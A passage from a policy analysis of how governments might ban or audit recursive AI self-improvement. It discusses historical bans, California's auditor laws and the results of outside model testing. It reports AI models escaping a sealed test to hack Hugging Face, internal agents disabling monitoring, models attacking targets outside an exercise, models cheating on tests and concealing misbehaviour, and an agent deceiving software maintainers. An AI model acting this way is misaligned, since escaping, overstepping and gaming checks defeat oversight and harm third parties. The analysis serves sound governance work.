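The last column is probably too pessimistic. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the big algorithmic improvements of the past decade help mainly in large training runs. One widely used estimate puts the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs it could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. An eight-chip laboratory might therefore gain much less from modern algorithms than a frontier company does. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they had ever larger runs to design for, and that under a ban they would look for different ones.

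How much compute a secret project needs also depends on whether it wants to lead or to catch up. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and found that training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. But the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when the study included smaller developers. Away from the frontier, some of the saving comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A ban on new frontier models would prevent developers from getting better models to distill, but the existing ones would remain.

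A compute threshold would thus be fairly good at stopping someone from building the world's most capable model, but bad at stopping them from reproducing last year's. That is a serious weakness if last year's model can already do AI research. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need to limit research as well as training, and research is the hardest part for inspectors to see.

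### Four earlier bans

People who say that technology bans always fail and people who say that they work can both find examples.

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it in February 1975 with rules that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, when the feared accidents didn't happen. Not everyone complied with the later rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA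 without his university's approval, and he lost research grants as a result.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example of a ban that failed. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments first got a detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

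Tens of thousands of people had worked in that programme, which is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret project. But the Soviet government was hiding its own project and punishing people who talked. An American company would find it much harder to hide one from the American government. The case is a better warning about foreign rivals, or about a government that exempts its own laboratories, than about domestic enforcement.

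Many countries forbid heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit. Chinese guidelines had ruled out implanting such embryos since 2003, but they carried little penalty. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not stop him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal law. The ban didn't prevent the experiment, and the world found out because He Jiankui wanted credit for it. Still, no rush of imitators followed in the next few years.

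The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful ban. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. They have eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances, and the ozone layer is recovering. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The violation went unreported for around six years, even though anyone with the right instruments could have measured the gas in the air.

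| Activity | Who could do it | Visibility | Commercial and military value | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small group of laboratories, many with public funding | Low from outside, but scientists wanted to publish | Commercial value mostly in the future | Safer experiments and weakened bacteria |
| Biological weapons | Any state with advanced biology | Low, since vaccine work looks similar | Some military value, little commercial | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
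| Heritable genome editing | Many skilled laboratories working with fertility clinics | Low until someone announces a birth | Small market, no clear military use | Embryo screening, in most cases |
| CFCs | A limited number of chemical producers | High, from factories and air samples | Large market, modest military use | Other chemicals, often from the same companies |
| RSI | A few frontier developers, but many groups for small experiments | High for large training runs, low for ideas | Very high for both | Slower research led by people |

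A ban on RSI would be easier to enforce in one respect, since a few companies control most of the necessary equipment, as they did with CFCs. In other respects, RSI would be harder to ban than any of the four earlier cases. Chemical companies could give up CFCs and sell something else to the same customers. An AI company that gave up automated research would have to return to a slower method while worrying about competitors. AI companies would also give up far more than the biologists did in 1974, who lost a few months of work before there was much of an industry.

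The cases also differ in how much harm one violation does. One factory leaking CFC-11 slightly delays the ozone layer's recovery, and He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk (the third was born in 2019). A ban that prevents 95% of such acts prevents most of the harm. If a single secret project could start a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement, preventing 95% of projects would be much less reassuring.

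### Secrecy, safety research and the value of delay

Opponents of a ban can make a strong case that law-abiding companies would stop while the work moved to other countries or to people willing to hide it. Cline went abroad to avoid his own university's rules, and an AI researcher would need to take even less equipment. Large data centres are harder to move, and most AI chips are in the United States, but Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

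A ban could also make the remaining companies more secretive. Anthropic measured its own progress and let METR look at the data, which is how outsiders know that the company has sped up. If using AI to improve AI were a crime, those measurements would be evidence against the company, and a sensible lawyer would advise it not to collect them.

Ball objects that a wide ban would hurt safety research. A legislature could exempt that work, but he points out in Hyperdimensional that studying how models work inside, or how to make them do what people intend, can also make them more capable. An exemption broad enough to be useful would also let companies carry on as before and call it safety research. The only obvious way around this is to license particular projects and put inspectors inside them, which would make the ban more like an audit system.

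Supporters of a ban can answer that it doesn't have to prevent every violation to work. A secret project can't advertise for staff, raise money openly or sell its model to the public, and without customers it would struggle to pay for more chips. The people running it would risk prison. Most investors would stay away if the company could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, as it could under the Sanders-Casar bill, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

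Scher's informal guess is that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative, and it assumes an international agreement, so a ban in one country would achieve less. Progress might also fall by less than effort, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. A partial slowdown could still be valuable. If a ban cut the yearly efficiency gain from 10-fold to 2-fold, the 10,000-chip run in the earlier table would take about ten years instead of three to shrink to eight chips. A hidden group short of chips would also find it harder than a frontier company to start a self-sustaining loop, because it could test fewer of its AI's ideas.

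The reply about delay is convincing as long as secret projects need both chips and rare human experts, because investigators can look for both. Scher warns that once AI systems can do the research themselves, chips alone will be enough. Barnett adds that no one can reliably prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A ban imposed after such systems exist would have to deal with the copies already made, so supporters counting on delay have good reason to want a ban before then.

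## When would a government audit have to happen, and what would it examine?

An audit system would let companies keep using AI in AI research as long as outsiders could examine how they do it. For recursive self-improvement (RSI), an audit just before a model goes on sale would be too late, because the model can spend months writing training code, running experiments and helping to build its successor before any customer sees it. The company might also never release the model. Governments usually examine risky products just before sale, which works for drugs and aircraft because they can't do much harm while they stay in the factory.

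Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, called internal deployment (a company's use of its own models) a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI. The problem has since become more obvious. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that developers used Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public couldn't yet use.

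### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-known of these incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models in a supposedly sealed environment. The models got out, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

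In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His central allegation is that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI told the press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

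An audit before public release would have come too late, and one before internal deployment might have too, because the models escaped during a test. Examiners have to run a model to find out what it can do, and running these models was dangerous. So someone would have to inspect the testing environment before the tests begin.

Inspectors would also need to watch ordinary internal use. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company could develop this problem within months of passing an inspection.

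### When could an examiner step in?

Before training starts, an examiner has no model to test but can check the plan, the security of the data centre and the procedure for shutting everything down. California nearly adopted a rule of this kind in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That objection looks weaker now, since an AI developer's own codebase is one of the riskier places to deploy an AI agent.

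Requiring a model to pass an audit before internal deployment fits recursive self-improvement best. An examiner could ask which systems the model will be allowed to change, who will review its work, and whether it can alter the tools that monitor it. But it is hard to say when internal deployment begins, because a long training run produces a series of intermediate versions, and researchers may try them out well before the run is over. Requiring an audit before every trial would constantly stop research, while requiring one only before company-wide use would let a small team use an unexamined model to design the next one.

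A rule that models must pass an audit before release is much easier to define, and a company that sells its models can't avoid it. The rule can't prevent the research that came earlier, but it gives the government leverage. A developer that has spent billions on a model needs to sell it, and will probably open its research records if permission to sell depends on that.

With continuous inspection, examiners have standing access and don't wait for a particular event. The case for it gets stronger as research speeds up. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that new models used to arrive every six to nine months, but began arriving every three to four months after developers learned to train reasoning models. Even in his cautious scenario, automated research brings a noticeably better model every month or two. At that pace, a yearly audit would happen once every six to twelve models.

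Some proposals would tie review to a model's capabilities. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed measure under which a new state commission would review notices of planned "capability expansions" and could delay the expansions in limited circumstances. A capability trigger addresses the concern more directly than a release date does, but developers would have to predict what their next models will be able to do, and new models' abilities often surprise them.

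This timing would be familiar to the companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically schedule tests during training and before and after deployment. But the companies mostly decide for themselves what counts as passing and what happens after a failure.

### Laws and promises so far

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in 2026 and covers internal use. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework must explain the company's risk assessments and safeguards before the company releases a frontier model or uses it extensively in-house. Developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the companies themselves write all the information the state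 receives about internal models.

The California Assembly considered an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a start date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

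The first public dispute over SB 53 came within months. In February 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an advocacy group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law. Ball took no position on whether it had, but noted that no trusted institution existed to settle the matter, so people argued about it online.

*Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 by Singer and colleagues (2026), defends the law as a first step. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait, and SB 53 gives them evidence to work with in the meantime. The study also concludes that California needs better outside assessment and a response to recursive self-improvement.

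On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, private bodies qualified to check AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with California law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the independence rules. For example, auditors can't review their own earlier work, and an audit firm can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months.

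Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although an audit may reduce its legal liability. One of the sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". The laws still allow developers to assess themselves, but any auditor they hire must be registered.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. In the European Union, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, fine providers, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These are the strongest powers any government now has, but they apply mainly to models on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing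 before a model enters that market. The Commission might therefore be unable to examine a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

Federal AI testing in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers agree to share. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's plan is presented as a list of duties, though its later steps depend on earlier ones that the plan doesn't mention. Funding is one obvious prerequisite. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and have it write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI.

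On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They can't be punished for breaking these promises. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the federal approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

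Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September by committing to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic also wants governments to require such access. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models, internal agents and test environments, which a release audit misses. But they have no legal right to stay, and neither pledge gives them power to halt a project.

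| Arrangement | Legal status | When outsiders can look | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | They rely on the company's own reports | The company |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from 2029 | When a developer hires them | The company |
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
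| CAISI testing | Voluntary | When a developer shares a model | The company |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | When the company's auditor visits | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Continuously | The company |
| California's November report | Proposal | Throughout training, development and deployment | The state, in an emergency |

### California's plan for licensed auditors

California's plan is in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which state agencies prepared with four outside experts. Newsom commissioned it in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), nine days after signing the two auditor laws, and published it in November. The main change, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state would set baseline standards and developers would have to undergo independent testing at every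 stage from training to deployment. None of this is law, and the legislature would have to pass most of it.

Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and keep assessing each developer. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. That would be a large improvement on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the company was allowed to redact. Companies could still keep trade secrets from the public.

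The report also suggests that state officials might assign auditors to developers, and could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked expertise. An auditor that depends on a developer for access has a reason to soften its criticism. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

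For recursive self-improvement in particular, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap that activity. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

One proposal would let officials order an emergency shutdown of a developer's model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. California's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened.

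According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would have to work with their cloud providers on plans for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technicians would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The article acknowledges that a model already running on someone else's independent servers would be hard to stop.

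The shutdown power probably would not have helped at Hugging Face, because the state would act only after someone had noticed the danger and the developer had refused or failed to contain it. Independent inspection of OpenAI's test environment would have had a better chance of preventing the attack. The faster reporting rule might not have applied either. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) notes that Newsom asked the experts to consider rewriting the definition of a critical incident to include such cases.

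California will not have a full audit system soon. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, Newsom's order requires the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and complete key work on the register of auditors by December 2027. If AI keeps improving at close to its recent speed, developers will have trained several more generations of models by then.

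### What could an auditor measure?

An auditor who got inside would need to know what to look for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that cover how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They then define an "oversight gap":

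oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

AI could widen the gap by producing more code than people can read, or by making mistakes that people don't recognise. But it could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can help check each other's work. So an auditor can't tell from the amount of automation alone whether a company is in trouble.

An audit might begin with spending and chips, because companies already keep records of both. Suppose a company's annual research budget is $6 billion for computing power and $2 billion for everything else, mostly researchers. Computing is 75% of the total. If it rises to $18 billion the next year and the rest stays the same, its share becomes 90%. That could mean AI is replacing human labour, or only that the company has paid for a bigger training run, so the auditor would have to find out how the company used the computing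 power. A shift towards running models inside the company would be better evidence of automated research.

The auditor could next look at what work people still do. Software can record how much time researchers spend writing code versus reviewing code that AI wrote. A permission list shows which actions an AI system may take without human approval. For each major decision, such as launching a training run, staff could report whether AI produced the options and whether they accepted its recommendation largely unchanged. Chan and colleagues caution that staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

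The auditor could then test whether review works. It could take a random sample of AI-written code, record what kind of human review the code received, and count the defects found later. It could also build a sealed copy of the company's research systems, instruct a model to sabotage an experiment there, and measure how often the company's monitors catch the sabotage. After the Hugging Face incident, an auditor would want to check first that the copy is properly sealed. This test doesn't measure whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions, so Chan and colleagues want companies to count real attempts as well.

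Those counts could easily mislead, because a company with good monitoring will find more attempts and may look worse than one that hardly checks. The metrics are more useful together. For example, if AI takes a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work become more common, an auditor has good reason to worry.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. They name the use of AI in major decisions, attempts at sabotage, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. Industry totals would help a government estimate whether improvements are compounding across companies, the possibility that Burtsev raised. But the totals could hide one company far ahead of the rest, so a regulator would also need figures for each company.

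Bodkin and colleagues make the more basic criticism that none of the metrics comes with a level at which research should stop. An auditor could report that a company has automated 60% of its research, and nobody would know whether that was acceptable.

### Can the researchers explain their own work?

Bodkin and colleagues propose a test with a clearer result, a "comprehension audit" in which researchers have to show that they understand the work they are responsible for. If they can't, the work stops. The audit is meant to keep human approval from becoming a formality, and developers' own accounts suggest that this danger is real. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

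The audit examines individual "contributions", each of which could be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. A contribution might consist of hundreds of agents' work. Whoever directed the agents and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.

Auditors have a fixed budget of audits and choose many of the contributions themselves, on grounds of importance, novelty or signs of weak human review. They pick some at random so that managers can't steer them towards the best teams. Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail. The chance that *n* random audits catch at least one of them is:

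1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, and 17 would miss the problem about 42% of the time. Random audits are therefore good at finding widespread ignorance but can easily miss a single badly understood project. That project might be the one that matters, so auditors also need to follow their suspicions when choosing what to examine.

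The auditors first study the code, experiments and records without telling the researchers responsible. Then they call a meeting on too little notice for the researchers to cram. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The researchers may use software to find and display their work, but they can't ask an AI to analyse it or answer for them. No one has to know everything, as long as someone in the group can explain each important part.

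There are three tiers of required understanding:

| Tier | What it covers | What researchers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the research process | A thorough explanation |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Good knowledge and evidence of proper care |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Nothing beyond what the field as a whole understands |

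The bottom tier is needed because nobody can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. An engineer who used agents to rebuild a data filter should be able to say what the filter removes, why the team chose its cut-off and what went wrong in testing. But she doesn't have to explain why the model trained on the filtered data got better at chemistry.

A contribution can pass, pass on conditions or fail. One critical gap in knowledge is enough to fail it. The company must then stop work on the contribution and pause every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back affected releases. If a meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold as though it had failed. Researchers can appeal to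 a review board, but the restrictions stay in place while the board decides. The company may not punish individuals for a failure, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

This gate can stop research while it is still going on, so it suits RSI well. It also makes the International Dialogues' demand for human approval concrete. But the company's own managers would carry out the stop, with auditors watching. Under a voluntary scheme, a manager who thought a rival was about to overtake the company could ignore the result. A legal mandate, with a regulator as the review board, would make that much harder.

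Some evidence suggests that people are reviewing code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with three quarters ending in June 2026. Regular contributors submitted 183% more code at the median. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Much of the drop may be due to the growth in code. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before while the amount of code rose 2.8-fold, comments per line would fall to about 35% of the earlier rate, though each line would still get less attention.

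Other results are less alarming. People kept reviewing about 80% of code changes with no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The clearest decline was among 42 accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of changes. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those changes, or about 40% in a fixed group of active projects, compared with around half in early 2024. Detection missed a good deal of AI use, and open-source projects may differ from frontier developers, so the data don't show how closely people at Anthropic or OpenAI read their models' code.

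No frontier developer has tried a comprehension audit. Researchers might pass by rehearsing, auditors might be lenient towards a client, and the grading rules are untested. A team can understand its work and still build something dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and call their proposal an early warning and a brake.

### Can officials write good standards?

Ball argues that governments shouldn't write detailed safety standards for automated AI research yet, because nobody knows which safeguards work best and advanced AI will change both the dangers and the tools for dealing with them. He doubts that officials could design and carry out standards that improved on what developers already do, and thinks trying would probably make safety worse. American bank regulators have been similarly cautious. Bodkin and colleagues report that the regulators' 2026 guidance on checking financial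 models leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are so new.

Ball still supports outside checks. In Hyperdimensional, he compares the present system to a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts but provides no auditors. He wants private experts, under federal supervision, to verify first of all that AI companies keep their public promises. An insurer could require these audits without any new law by covering only developers that pass them. Ball wrote this before he joined OpenAI, and he disclosed that he advised an auditing institute and held a small stake in an AI insurance company.

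Checking whether companies keep their promises is a sensible start, but it rewards vague promises. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate human review" than a promise of two reviewers for every change to its training code. At some point, someone outside the company has to decide what is good enough.

Licensed private auditors offer a way to do that without freezing the details in law. The government could require, for example, that people be able to stop any research agent quickly. Auditors would devise the tests and revise them as agents changed, and the government would judge the auditors by how well their tests worked. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, did much of the work behind this approach. She was one of California's four experts and co-wrote the comprehension audit proposal, and Ball says his ideas on private governance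 build on hers. He and California's experts therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly over whether the government should set the baseline and whether an individual state should be in charge at all. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, is also concerned about state control, and opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 partly because separate state rules could fragment the market.

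Private auditors can update a test faster than a legislature can amend a law. But they would also decide, in practice, how strict the law is, and with only a handful of frontier developers to audit, losing one client would hurt their business. Ball himself warns that the industry might capture the auditors, that audits might turn into box-ticking, and that the cost might keep new companies out. Licences and state-assigned auditors would reduce the danger of capture, but only if the state employed people who could tell a good test from a bad one. These officials may not need to know how to build a safe AI researcher, but they would need to know enough to recognise when an auditor lacks that knowledge.

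## How well have outside tests and audits worked so far?

Outside testers have been good at finding out what AI models can do but much worse at predicting what they will do. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose best-documented tests cover hacking rather than AI research. These tests still matter for recursive self-improvement because an AI agent that does research for a developer works inside the developer's network. An agent that can get past security controls could tamper with the next model or with the tools that monitor it.

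### What the UK institute found

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which require exploiting a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

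Because ten attempts is a small sample, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but luck alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Better evidence of progress is that the newer version also got through a second simulated network, which no model had done before.

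Neither network had defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

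That prediction was wrong. AISI announced in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The result has important limits because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also let the models start further inside than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation,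 but thought many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. Irregular, a private tester, got a less dramatic result. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did much better than its predecessor on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none at the top level.

AISI also tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of an assignment. It put the model in a simulated security exercise where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't reach any real system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI forbade internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500.

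In a separate count that AISI published in late September, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes.

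### Did the results change any releases?

None of these findings is publicly known to have stopped a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and included AISI's results in the system card. It had rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the top level in its safety framework, but attributes that rating to its own investigation. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published the Zero Energy results. OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. AISI may have influenced these decisions in private.

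There is better evidence that outside testing improves safeguards. AISI's experts took six hours to find a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem meant AISI could not check the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by DSIT, the British government department responsible for AISI, states that the time needed to find such a method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. DSIT is describing its own institute's work, and companies have their own reasons to fix their products. Even so, telling a developer about a specific flaw is much more useful than giving a general warning.

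Some people doubt that high scores in hacking tests mean very much. As Epoch AI describes their argument, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat a score as a forecast. AISI measures what a model can do when someone directs it to attack after switching off its safeguards, which ordinary customers can't switch off.

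### What the testers missed

In late June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had noticed such behaviour and shared it, which METR called a "reassuring sign" that the company would also catch something worse. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

METR focused on what the model could do and warned that testing before release couldn't establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring. It did not declare the model harmless, but it put too much weight on OpenAI's ability to notice trouble in time.

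AISI had a failure of its own in July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

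AISI had given the agents open internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters and set up no live monitoring of the test. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough. Its security team noticed odd network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour.

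AISI had already reported warning signs. A week earlier, it said it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and in April it said that an agent in a sealed test environment had worked out which organisation was testing it. But the Mythos Preview tests published in April had measured what the model could do when told to attack, not what models do without that instruction, which was the issue in the July incident.

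AISI turned what it learned into the simulated exercise for GPT-6 Astra. Examiners in any industry improve their tests this way, but they can only recreate failures that somebody has already seen. AISI calls spotting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more chances for accidents like this one, so it would have to regulate the testers' security as well as the developers'.

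### One model, three scores

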